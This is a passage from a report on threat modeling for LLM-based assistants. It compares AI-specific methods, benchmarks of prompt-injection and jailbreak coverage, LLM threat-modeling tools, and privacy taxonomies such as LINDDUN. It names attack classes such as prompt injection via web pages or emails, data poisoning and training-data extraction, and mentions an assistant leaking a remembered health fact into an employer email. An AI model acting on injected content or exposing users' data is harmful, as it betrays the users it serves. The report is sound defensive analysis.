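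In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three AI-specific methods on a product from a small or medium-sized firm. The product reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. Three of its components use a language model, and its diagram has ten processes, seven data stores, 27 flows and two outside parties. STRIDE per element would give 166 pairs of element and threat type for the whole diagram. The researchers analysed only the parts that the models directly affect, which they took to be four processes and the flows in and out of them.

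A database search in June 2025 returned 337 papers, of which eight passed screening. The researchers wanted methods that were aimed at generative AI and had already been tried on a case study. Only two qualified, so they relaxed the case-study requirement to include a third.

- AIaaS, short for AI-as-a-Service, sorts what needs protecting into data, model, environment and process. For each group it supplies threats based on STRIDE, with countermeasures.
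- ADMIn starts from the three places where an attacker can strike, the dataset, the model and the input, and supplies ready-made attack categories for each.
- ThreatFinderAI adds AI-specific parts, such as prompts and pretrained models, to the data-flow diagram. It then helps analysts build attack graphs, which show how one step of an attack leads to the next, from public sources that include MITRE ATLAS. It is the only one of the three with its own software.

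The researchers applied each method themselves and matched the resulting threats to the 2025 edition of the OWASP list. They judged that one of its ten entries did not apply to the system.

| OWASP entry (2025) | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Sensitive information disclosure | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Supply chain | – | – | – |
| Data and model poisoning | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
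| Improper output handling | – | – | – |
| Excessive agency | – | – | – |
| System prompt leakage | – | – | – |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | – | – | – |
| Unbounded consumption | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Total | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

All three methods together give the same four categories as ADMIn alone. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues credit ThreatFinderAI with the broadest support, which is true if you count the parts of the diagram it flagged. ThreatFinderAI has 21 matches between a category and a process or flow, compared with 18 for ADMIn and 15 for AIaaS.

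The gaps weaken the case for AI-specific methods. All three methods missed excessive agency and misinformation, the entries that cover the rent rise and the wrong dose. Three of the four categories they found have close counterparts in STRIDE: information disclosure, tampering (for poisoning) and denial of service (for unbounded consumption). By this measure, the methods could mainly add prompt injection to STRIDE, and AIaaS missed that too, although the system reads mail from strangers. But nobody applied plain STRIDE to the system, so the study cannot show how much the methods add.

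Seven of the firm's developers then rated the methods on seven criteria, including whether each helped identify important threats and whether it raised threats they would otherwise have missed. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average rating on every criterion. ADMIn scored lower than the others on several, perhaps because the firm rents its models and had little use for a list of attacks on models. All three methods got their lowest ratings for threats that involve how people use the system.

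The developers had not applied any of the methods. They based their ratings on the researchers' report, which included the coverage results, so the ratings do not independently confirm those results. ThreatFinderAI's good rating for effort is especially weak evidence, since effort is hard to judge without trying a method.

The developers' comments are more informative. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. This supports the modest claim that AI-specific knowledge helps a team that has none. The developers also wanted templates, a short training session and a link to their work-tracking system.

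### Why coverage of a list is a weak measure

A team could cover all nine applicable OWASP categories by copying out their headings, without looking at the product. A category also counts as covered once the team lists a single threat in it. Like recall, coverage ignores severity and gives no credit for new kinds of attack.

The score also depends on how the list defines its categories. AIaaS includes evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates the input to change the model's behavior. That is close to OWASP's description of prompt injection, but Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues assigned a category only when the match was clear. A more generous marker could have given AIaaS four categories as well, which would have removed the only difference between the totals. AIaaS also covers model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, so it would probably have scored a point under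 the 2023 edition's separate entry for model theft.

The comparison may also favour ThreatFinderAI slightly, because one of its sources is the OWASP AI Exchange, a related collection from the same foundation.

The blanks in the table are still informative, because if three methods lead nobody to identify misinformation as a threat, a team that uses them needs another prompt to consider it. But the papers that introduced these methods date from 2024, so the result does not apply to PHANTOM-B or to OWASP's list for agents. PHANTOM-B includes an explicit question about over-reliance. An experiment with analysts could test whether that question leads people to notice a case like the rent rise.

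### What public benchmarks test

Teams can also check for threats by testing a model against a benchmark, a fixed set of attacks or tasks with a scoring rule. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the known range of attacks public benchmarks cover. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 research papers and sort them into 401 types, then added 106 types missing from the papers. They arranged all 507 in a grid, with four rows for the attacker's targets, each based on a STRIDE category, and six columns for the kinds of defence an attack gets around. Human reviewers agreed with 92% of the 200 model classifications they checked.

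Each number in the table below is a count of attack types. H marks a cell covered, fully or in part, by HarmBench, which tests whether attacks can get harmful output from a model. IA marks a cell covered by both InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents against instructions hidden in outside data.

| Target | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images and other media | Indirect injection | Model internals |
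|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past safety training | 78 H | 108 H | 125 H | 53 H | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 IA | 0 |
| Stealing information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 IA | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells (25%), or four (17%) without the two that HarmBench covers only in part. Three more benchmarks added no cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo are in the same two cells in Iyer and colleagues' table, although they write that the three main benchmarks never overlap.

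Coverage is much higher when measured by attack types instead of cells, since the covered cells hold 409 of the 507 types, or 81%. The researchers prefer the lower figure because the higher one gives more weight to popular research topics, which aren't necessarily important threats. That concern is reasonable, but the lower figure gives a cell with one known attack the same weight as a cell with 125. One of the six covered cells contains no attack types, although the hotel page that steals a booking confirmation would naturally belong there. The zero therefore probably reflects how the researchers sorted attacks more than how rare this one is.

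The bottom row is empty because none of the six benchmarks tests for attacks that increase token use, though published attacks have made models use 46 times as many tokens as normal. A company whose assistant does well on all six still doesn't know whether a web page could run up its bill.

This does not show that analysts overlook such attacks. STRIDE per element raises denial of service for twelve of the 51 pairs in the example assistant, and all three methods in the email study identified unbounded consumption. Threat models can therefore cover a threat fairly well even when the public tests miss it. The grid also leaves out things that analysts should consider. Iyer and colleagues dropped spoofing and repudiation because they thought neither applied to attacks on a running model. They also collected only attacks, so the grid has no cell for failures that aren't attacks, such as the wrong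 dose.

### Language models as analysts

Threat modeling takes people so long that it is tempting to leave it to a language model. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, describe a tool that does this for applications with a language model inside. It works in four stages:

1. It collects descriptions of the system, such as requirements, design documents and diagrams, along with earlier threat models of the same or similar products.
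2. It searches this collection for the documents most relevant to the request and passes them to the model.
3. It builds a prompt from a standing instruction to do threat modeling, the user's own request and the retrieved material. The model writes the threat model from this prompt, drawing on sources such as STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP list.
4. It checks the format of the result and tests its content, then reports a "health score" so that the user can decide whether to try again.

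The designers plan for the tool to write a new threat model whenever the design gains a component, which would suit a product that changes often. A company would need to ensure that replacing the language model also prompts a new analysis. The designers admit that the field still has no established way to measure a threat model's quality, which makes the health score hard to interpret.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) scored ThreMoLIA without relying on an expert's list. The researchers used two applications that other people had deliberately built with security flaws, for practice. AzureGoat, a cloud application, has seven known flaws, and VulnBank, a banking application with an AI customer-support feature, has 63. The researchers gave a diagram and description of each application, but not the list of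 flaws, to ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a diagram using STRIDE. For each flaw, an expert then decided whether any threat in the output described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

| Application and input | Known flaws | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBank, diagram and description | 63 | 46 | 35 |
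| VulnBank, with some project documents | 63 | 54 | Not run |
| VulnBank, with more documents | 63 | 52 | Not run |
| VulnBank, the last two results merged | 63 | 58 | Not run |

At its best, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws, while Microsoft's tool covered 39. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the AI customer-support feature, and ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered all ten. This is the clearest evidence here that a tool with only general security knowledge can miss a whole class of AI threats. The evidence is about a tool, though, and a person using STRIDE who knows about prompt injection could have found some of those flaws.

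The ten AI flaws also account for less than half of ThreMoLIA's lead. The other 16 flaws were in ordinary software, where lists written for AI should make little difference. The language model's general knowledge or the extra documents seem more likely to explain them. When both tools had only the diagram and description, the gap narrowed to 53 flaws against 39.

Merging results helped here, as it had with the student teams. The two VulnBank results with documents each missed flaws that the other included, and the one with more documents covered two fewer flaws.

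The researchers did not count false positives. They argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, and that there is no limit to how many valid threats an analyst could list. That is reasonable, but it means a tool that printed every threat in every catalogue would get a perfect score. The researchers were also testing their own tool, and GPT-5's training data may have included both applications, though they renamed the applications to reduce the risk that the model would recognize them.

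### Invented threats and missed threats

Staff at the bank JPMorgan measured false positives directly. *Auspex* (2025) describes a tool that uses GPT-4 Turbo to turn a system diagram into a list of threats. Its prompts contain the working knowledge of experienced threat modelers. Eight experts each judged the tool's output for a real banking system they had already analysed by hand. They marked 85 of the 246 threats as false positives, a precision of 65%. The Leuven students' precision was 81%, although their markers used a different standard.

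Even the experts may not have agreed on what a false positive is, and they still rated 16 of the 85 as realistic threats. The study also has no figure for missed threats, because the experts wrote their own threat models too differently for the researchers to use them as a reference.

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with threats that novices and experts had found in two systems that identify people by biometrics, such as their faces. The tools performed poorly, especially on the threats that experts had found. Prompting mattered about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability.

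This is hard to reconcile with ThreMoLIA finding 65 of 70 flaws. GPT-5 may be better than the models in the earlier tools. The tasks also differed. Practice applications contain flaws that teachers want students to recognise, while an expert may notice something peculiar to one system. The biometric study also used software to match threats by similar wording, which can miss a match when two people describe the same problem differently.

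The choice of reference can change a score greatly. In *ACSE-Eval*, Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025) had security engineers write threat models for 100 cloud systems, then measured how many of the engineers' threats a language model captured. With the same inputs, GPT-4.1 scored 98.7% by STRIDE category, 90.0% by the OWASP list for web applications and 49.9% by MITRE ATT&CK technique. STRIDE has only six categories, so a long and varied answer will touch most of them even if it is poor. A vendor could quote the 98.7% alone, so a buyer should ask which reference a score is based on.

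Other tests measure how well models sort threats that somebody else has found. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models on sorting threats to mobile networks into STRIDE categories, and the best accuracy was 72%. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), some of the models' answers were empty, used categories that STRIDE does not have, or gave an explanation that contradicted the label. Wrong labels matter less than missed threats, and human experts also disagree about which STRIDE category prompt injection belongs in.

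A threat description can be correct but still not useful. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, think a good description points to the design flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system being analysed. Language models can produce much better descriptions than older tools. For a phone that recognises its owner's face, a traditional tool might only report that someone could impersonate the user. A language model produced a more specific threat, in which an attacker holds up a high-quality photograph or video. But models also repeat standard security advice without adapting it to the system. One tool listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a countermeasure.

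Most of these results come from older models. Newer ones will probably miss less, but fluent answers still need checking. In *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack looked at a recent model's answer to a request for a code audit. The answer began with the assets at risk and the likely attackers, and he called it "a bad threat model".

### Whether the advice helps people judge threats

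If a third of the threats a tool proposes are wrong, a person or a model has to filter them out. Wäspi (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*, extended ThreatFinderAI so that a language model proposes threats from a data-flow diagram and then checks them in a separate step. Wäspi evaluated the results through interviews and found the approach promising, but interviews cannot reveal threats that neither the model nor the interviewees thought of.

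*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) tested whether a model's advice helps people tell real threats from bogus ones. In the pilot, 41 master's students judged threats to two common software tasks. Each student saw ten real threats and ten that the researchers had made up. Some students could ask GPT-3.5 for advice, some had a data-flow diagram, some had both and some had neither. The last column adds the real threats that students accepted to the made-up ones that they rejected. Guessing would give about 10 out of 20.

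| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Right answers (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model's advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and model's advice | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students who had the model's advice accepted more real threats but more false ones too. Those with only the advice did barely better overall than those with no help, and those with both the advice and a diagram did little better than guessing. All 21 students who could consult the model took its first answer. Ten of them still thought it was useful for one task, and 14 thought so for the other.

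The pilot was small, only two of the 21 students who used the model had any hands-on security experience, and GPT-3.5 is now very old. A newer model would presumably give better advice, but a novice would have just as much trouble telling when that advice was wrong. Accepting too many threats may be tolerable when the aim is to avoid missing any and an expert will review the list. It is a bad tradeoff for teams without an expert, and those teams are the most likely to want the tool.

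Mbaka and Tuma planned to repeat the experiment with professionals hired through online platforms. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues summarise a later article by Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, as finding that written descriptions of the system and the threats are sometimes more useful than the diagram for checking whether an analysis is complete. In the pilot, too, students with a diagram gave fewer right answers than those without one, whether or not they had the model's advice. So a team that wants people to check machine-generated threats should probably give them a plain description of what the assistant does and for whom, along with the diagram the machine used.

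## Privacy categories for assistants

The example assistant reads the user's mail, logs every conversation and remembers facts about the user. STRIDE's only category for what could go wrong with this information is information disclosure, which applies when somebody sees data they have no right to see. The company is usually allowed to read its own log, so this category doesn't cover cases where the company keeps the log for ten years or uses it to work out that the user is ill.

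LINDDUN is a privacy taxonomy modeled on STRIDE. Wuyts's *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures* (2015) explains and tests it. The name stands for seven categories, some of which have changed slightly since then. The table paraphrases the current definitions, which *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling* (Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues) takes from the method's website.

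| Category | Meaning | In the example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Associating data or actions to learn more about a person or group | The log connects questions about debt with questions about a new job |
| Identifying | Learning who somebody is | A conversation without a name mentions a street, an employer and a rare illness |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to prove that somebody did or said something | The log proves that the user asked about divorce |
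| Detecting | Working out from observation that somebody is involved | A flatmate sees a reminder to ring a debt helpline |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, processing or sharing too much personal data | The tool runner fetches the whole mailbox to find one booking |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Giving people too little information about their data, or too little say in its use | The user does not know that the memory exists |
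| Non-compliance | Departing from the law, standards or good practice | The company has no rule for deleting old logs |

As in STRIDE per element, an analyst matches the categories to the elements of a data-flow diagram, then uses threat trees, such as one for linking in a data store, to find specific threats. The analyst records the threats that apply and the assumptions behind them. In three further steps, the analyst ranks the threats and chooses remedies.

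LINDDUN GO is a card version of LINDDUN for people with less privacy training. It replaces about 100 leaves of the LINDDUN threat trees with 35 cards. Each card describes a threat and where it could arise, with questions and examples. Players take turns drawing cards, and the group discusses whether each threat applies. Going through the deck typically takes several hours.

STRIDE treats non-repudiation as a property to protect, while LINDDUN treats it as a threat because people sometimes need to be able to deny things. They therefore lead to opposite advice about the example assistant's log. After the hotel attack, the company needs to know exactly what text the model received, but the same log could show that the user asked how to leave a violent husband. A team that uses only one of the lists may not notice this conflict. One compromise would be to keep the full text only for exchanges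 that led to an action, such as a sent email, and delete the rest sooner.

Wuyts also distinguishes hard privacy, where people hand over as little data as possible, from soft privacy, where they have already handed over their data and have to trust whoever holds it. An assistant that answers mail offers mostly soft privacy, because it can do little without the data.

### How much LINDDUN finds

The journal article *Empirical evaluation of a privacy-focused threat modeling methodology* (Wuyts, Scandariato and Joosen, 2014) reports three studies in which Wuyts evaluated LINDDUN.

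In one study, eight master's students in three teams had 13 hours to analyse the requirements of a health-records system or a smart electricity grid. Together, the teams reported 18 correct threats and four incorrect ones, and missed 30, for a recall of 18/48, or 0.375. Wuyts reports a precision of 0.85, but the teams' counts give 18/22, or 0.82.

A larger study had 54 master's students in 27 teams analyse the design of a smart-metering system. On average, a team spent 33 hours and found 11.75 correct threats. Precision was 0.71 and recall was 0.56, while Wuyts had hoped for at least 0.80 on both. The recall is higher than the 0.36 that Scandariato and colleagues found for STRIDE, but the two studies used different systems and counted threats differently.

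These figures are circular in the same way as the STRIDE figures. Two experts produced the reference list of 22 threats by applying LINDDUN themselves. Markers also rejected an average of 1.27 threats per team for not following the method, some because they matched no LINDDUN tree.

The third study avoids this problem. Three privacy researchers who did not know LINDDUN spent about a week on the same smart-metering system and found 24 different valid threats between them. Eleven of those were among the 22 that the experts had found with LINDDUN, so the two groups found 35 in total.

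| Who looked | Threats found | Share of the combined 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Three privacy researchers together | 24 | 69% |
| Two experts using LINDDUN | 22 | 63% |
| An average student team using LINDDUN | About 12 | About a third |

The last row is only roughly comparable, because the student teams drew their own diagrams and made their own assumptions. Still, it suggests that a beginner using LINDDUN will find fewer threats than the recall of 0.56 implies.

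The three privacy researchers identified very different threats. They had only three in common, and LINDDUN missed one of them, inference (deducing new information about people from the available data). Each researcher also raised a different case of the system collecting, storing or sharing more data than it needed, and LINDDUN missed these too. Wuyts added both kinds of threat to the threat trees. Three researchers and one system are a small sample, but the lack of inference in the original trees is worrying for anyone who wants to use them on an assistant, since drawing conclusions from text is much of what a language model does.

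The students found the catalogue of trees useful but its descriptions unclear. Some participants in the smaller study feared it would limit their creative thinking and suggested brainstorming first, then using LINDDUN to check for gaps. The security professionals in the air-traffic experiment preferred the same order.

Langthaler and colleagues tried LINDDUN GO in 2025 on a charging station for electric cars shared by a local energy community. None of the three analysts had used LINDDUN or STRIDE before. They compared a design in which an outside company predicted demand from members' detailed meter readings with one in which the community made the predictions itself. By their count, 19 of the 35 cards applied to both designs, but they considered linking and identifying a problem only when the readings went to the outside company. The cards also led them to threats they had not planned for,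 especially users' lack of information and control.

Two categories, detecting and non-compliance, did not work well. The analysts could not assess detecting because their diagram left out details such as error messages. The diagram also contained nothing about legal compliance, so they marked four non-compliance cards as threats and treated them as a list of topics for later. The students in Wuyts's larger study had also struggled with detecting, and none of the 27 teams found the one such threat on the reference list.

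Langthaler and colleagues praise the completeness of the analysis, but they had no independent list to compare it with. They had also designed the less private version themselves, so they knew which weakness the cards should reveal.

### Where an assistant strains the categories

Several of the privacy categories are harder to apply to an assistant than to a smart meter, because a meter records electricity use at regular intervals, while people tell an assistant whatever is on their minds.

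Suppose the user tells the assistant that they have stopped taking their antidepressants and that nobody else knows. Under data disclosure, the team should ask whether the system collects too much. They will probably say no, because the assistant cannot reply without reading the message. Langthaler and colleagues concluded much the same about sharing meter readings with the forecasting company, because the company needed data for its work, although they also thought that combined readings from many households would be enough. For the assistant, the more useful questions are how long the message stays in the log, which falls under data disclosure, and whether the user knows who can read it, which falls under unawareness.

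Non-repudiation also matters more for assistants because people confide in them. Wuyts says it applies only to highly specific applications such as whistle-blowing and electronic voting, and the markers counted every non-repudiation threat that students reported for the smart meters as wrong. That makes sense for meter readings, which a supplier needs for billing. But an assistant's log may contain things the user would want to be able to deny to a spouse, an employer or a court.

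Inference is harder to see on the diagram. If a user asks about morning sickness, cancels a wine order and looks for a bigger flat, the model may conclude that the user is pregnant, and the tool runner may write this to memory. LINDDUN's linking category covers this threat, since the model has combined several actions to learn more about a person. But a team that lists personal data by looking at what users submit will miss the conclusion, which first appears on the flow from the model to the tool runner. The conclusion may also be wrong, and LINDDUN barely covers false information beyond the user's ability to correct or erase it.

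An assistant with memory can bring a true fact into the wrong setting. Suppose a user asks in January about treatment for a drinking problem. In March, the user asks for help with an email requesting flexible working hours, and the assistant's draft to the employer mentions the treatment. Doshi and colleagues' calendar assistant made much the same mistake within a single task. The Identifying category adds little here because the user has logged in under their own name. The Linking category applies, but it applies to almost everything in a memory meant to connect conversations.

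A better test is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which Wuyts summarises. It holds that information should move only in ways that suit the context and its norms. The assistant can take the treatment into account when the user asks for a quiet place to meet a friend, but should not mention it in a letter to the employer. A team could apply this test under data disclosure, which covers excessive sharing, but would have to consider where each fact came from as well as where it is going.

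Users also paste in other people's data. A user who wants advice about a friend's divorce might paste in six months of the friend's messages. Wuyts explains that under European law, the data subject is the person the data is about, even if someone else created it. The data subjects here include the friend, who has never seen the assistant's privacy notice and has no account from which to delete the messages. LINDDUN GO has an unawareness card for data that contains other people's personal information, but the usual remedies, such as a clearer notice or a settings page, reach only the user. The team could instead keep facts about third parties out of memory and delete pasted text when the conversation ends.

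### Twelve types of AI privacy risk

A taxonomy written for AI products might deal with some of these cases more directly. Lee and colleagues use one that some of them published in 2024. It has twelve risk types, draws on privacy law, and includes harms that need no attacker.

| Risk type | Meaning | In the example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Watching, listening to or recording what a person does | Logging every conversation |
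| Identification | Linking data to a person's identity | Matching an anonymous conversation to its author |
| Aggregation | Combining data to infer more than it states | Concluding that the user is pregnant |
| Phrenology and physiognomy | Inferring character or feelings from physical features | Judging a job applicant's honesty from a photograph |
| Secondary use | Using data for a new purpose without consent | Using conversations about illness to sell insurance |
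| Exclusion | Failing to give people notice and control | Giving the friend no way to delete the pasted messages |
| Insecurity | Protecting stored data carelessly | Leaving the memory open to all staff |
| Exposure | Revealing intimate things that people learn to conceal | Describing a user's infection to colleagues |
| Distortion | Spreading false or misleading information about people | Telling an employer that an applicant was once sacked, when it never happened |
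| Disclosure | Revealing or improperly sharing a person's data | Sending the booking confirmation to a stranger |
| Increased accessibility | Making sensitive information easier for more people to reach | Gathering scattered web pages about a private person into one profile |
| Intrusion | Disturbing a person's solitude in physical space | Reading a reminder aloud during dinner |

Aggregation describes the pregnancy case exactly, and distortion covers the possibility that the conclusion is wrong. To check for secondary use, a team compares why the company collected data with how it later uses it. LINDDUN's data disclosure category can cover secondary use, but only if the team thinks to ask what counts as excessive, and for what purpose.

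The AI taxonomy also has gaps, so an analyst who used it in place of LINDDUN would lose two categories that matter more for an assistant than for a smart meter. None of its twelve types covers non-repudiation (being able to prove what somebody said) or detecting (for example, working out from a reminder that somebody needs help with debt).

### Threats from the trained model

*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) separates privacy threats that belong to a particular data flow, such as sending someone's face scan without encryption, from threats that come from what a model has learned, wherever the data flows. The second category includes membership inference, in which an attacker tests whether a certain person's record was in the training data. It also includes model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private features from the model's output, and training-data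 extraction, in which an attacker prompts a language model to repeat text it was trained on.

How much this matters for the example assistant depends on whose data trained the model. If the company trains on its users' conversations, one user might extract another's secrets. If it rents a model and doesn't train on conversations, the people at risk are those whose data was already in the model. They may never have used the assistant, and deleting the log would not help them.

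The PriMod4AI tool gives a language model a description of one data flow at a time, together with relevant entries from LINDDUN and from a catalogue of AI privacy threats, even though the researchers themselves point out that threats from the model do not correspond to specific flows. The catalogue mixes threats such as training-data extraction with AI-assisted hacking and a general risk of non-compliance. In an example from the face-login system, the tool puts model inversion under LINDDUN's "disclosure of information", so it adds specific knowledge to an existing category.

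Savaliya and colleagues tested the tool on a face-login system and a self-driving car. Depending on the system and the language model, it reproduced 78% to 85% of the pairings of flow and LINDDUN category that PILLAR, another tool that uses a language model, reported. On the car, PILLAR flagged an average of nearly six of the seven categories per flow. If almost every category applies to almost every flow, the tools can easily match, and the match does little to help a team decide where to start.

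The researchers had no expert-checked list of AI-specific threats, so they measured how often two language models agreed. The models agreed on 78% of threats to the face-login system and 72% of those to the car. The matching rule was generous, merging two threat names when shared words made up more than a fifth of all the words in them. "Model inversion attack" and "model extraction attack" would count as the same threat, although the second means copying a model. Both models could also be wrong about a threat they agreed on.

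### The Privy experiment

Privy, Lee and colleagues' adaptation of Farsight, comes in two versions. One is a worksheet with fixed questions. The other uses GPT-4.1 to suggest a product's possible uses and privacy risks, and to ask questions that help people think of remedies. The researchers tested both with 24 people who work on AI products but are not privacy experts, and half used each version. Participants assessed either a meeting assistant that summarises calls or a feature that selects the audience for a social-media post.

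Each person had 25 minutes to describe the three risks they thought most important to address, then 15 minutes to plan remedies. Thirteen privacy experts rated the resulting 72 risks without knowing which version each person had used. On the six-point scale, 4 meant "slightly agree" and 5 meant "agree".

| What the experts rated | With the language model | With the worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
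| The risk could have a significant impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan addresses the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

GPT-4.1 clearly helped people write better assessments, although they rated the two versions about equally useful. Some of them accepted its risk descriptions unchanged, so the experts' ratings partly reflect the model's writing. The experts also found the descriptions clearer, and clarity can make a risk seem more relevant.

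The experiment does not show whether the taxonomy helped, because both groups had it. It also cannot measure coverage, because a person who noticed all twelve types of risk would hand in three, the same number as a person who noticed only three.

Practitioners may overlook secondary use. The researchers also asked each expert to name the three most important types of risk for the product, and secondary use accounted for five of the experts' 39 choices. The practitioners chose it for four of their 72 risks, and only one of those four came from the group with the language model. The numbers are too small to prove a difference, but a team would need to think of secondary use in the next case.

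### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI, which ran a service for talking to AI companions, faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. It then announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). After that, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026).

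In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

Finding a category for the sale is easy in hindsight, but a harder test of a list is whether a team working through it at the design stage would have thought of the sale.

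Secondary use is the closest category, but not a perfect fit. It applies if the buyer uses old chats for advertising without consent, but a buyer that uses them only to keep the same companions running can argue that the purpose has not changed. Either way, the chats have a new owner whom users did not choose, which also raises the categories of disclosure and exclusion in Lee and colleagues' taxonomy.

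In LINDDUN, the sale of stored chats in a bankruptcy could come under data disclosure, unawareness or non-compliance. But a team working from the diagram would struggle to find this threat, because the diagram shows no future buyer or data flow to one. The most promising prompt is the LINDDUN GO card about storing data for longer than necessary. A team can act on it without imagining a bankruptcy, and a company cannot sell chats it has deleted. But companion services have a reason to keep old chats, because users expect their companions to remember past conversations.

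A list of privacy risks that focuses on security could miss the sale of data, which needs no intruder or mistake. *Privacy in the Age of AI* (Billiris, Gill and Bandara, 2025) lists 19 AI privacy risks collected from 45 studies, including unauthorised access, training-data memorisation and human error. None covers selling data or using it for a new purpose. The closest is keeping data too long, which the paper treats as a risk because it increases exposure to breaches.

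PriMod4AI's distinction also matters for users under 18. If the company trained its models on their chats, leaving those chats out of the sale would not remove what the models had learned from them.

### Changes to the categories

Teams can keep LINDDUN's seven categories, since most of these cases fit under one of them. They have a greater need for questions that help them think of the cases.

| Category | Question to add for an assistant | Support |
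|---|---|---|
| Linking | What could the model conclude about someone that nobody told it, and where would it store that? | All three of Wuyts's privacy researchers raised inference, and the original trees missed it |
| Data disclosure | Who might own this data later, and what could they use it for? | The Character.AI sale |
| Data disclosure | In which settings may a remembered fact reappear? | Contextual integrity and the calendar assistant |
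| Unawareness | How can people whom users write about find out, object or correct something false? | The legal definition of a data subject, and the distortion and exclusion types |
| Non-repudiation and detecting | What could the log prove, and what could a bystander work out? | Mainly argument, plus the detecting threat that all 27 student teams missed |
| Data disclosure, applied to the model | Whose data trained the model, and could someone get it to repeat that data? | The published attacks in PriMod4AI's catalogue |

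The question about inference has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from a smart-metering system. The question about future owners rests on one striking case. No experiment has compared teams that have these questions with teams that don't. Privy could be adapted to make this comparison by letting people list as many risks as they can find.

Two of the questions also require changes to the diagram. The people whom users write about and a possible future owner should both appear as outside parties, with a dotted arrow from the conversation log to the future owner. For the example assistant, this adds only two boxes and one arrow, and it is worth doing because it makes the team discuss who gets the log if the company fails.

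## User harm and misuse categories for assistants

Privacy categories cover what happens to information about people. They cover much less of the harm that a conversation can do to the user, or that the assistant's writing can do to someone else. A company could delete its logs on time and keep them from every outsider, and its assistant could still tell a user to take twice the safe dose or write a letter that causes a neighbour to lose money.

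Lists of security breaches miss both user harm and misuse, for different reasons. If a lonely user talks to the assistant every night and gradually stops seeing friends, an analyst working through STRIDE would find nothing wrong, as with the rent rise, and might not find much wrong with any single conversation either. The neighbour's case does involve an attacker, but the attacker is a customer using the assistant to write a letter, which is one of its intended uses.

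Speakers at a June OWASP conference described a growing class of threats that harm people without compromising the system (OWASP, 2026). They blamed the way engineers think more than technical limits, because many engineers find the language of human rights too abstract to work with. A more concrete approach is to review the product twice, once treating the user as the person harmed and once as the person harming someone else.

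### The user as victim

The best public figures on how often troubled users turn to an assistant come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of people active in a given week who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, or heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The service had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder worked out the number of people behind each share. For psychosis or mania:

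0.07% of 800,000,000 = 0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people

The last two columns show how often GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, replied as OpenAI wanted in difficult test conversations before and after an October 2025 update.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
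| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

Microsoft's warning against ranking threats by likelihood applies here because even a 0.07% share is more than half a million people a week.

These figures count people in distress, not people harmed by ChatGPT. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have got good help. OpenAI also warns that the groups overlap and that its estimates could change materially. The same people may be counted in more than one week, so multiplying 560,000 by 52 could overstate the yearly total.

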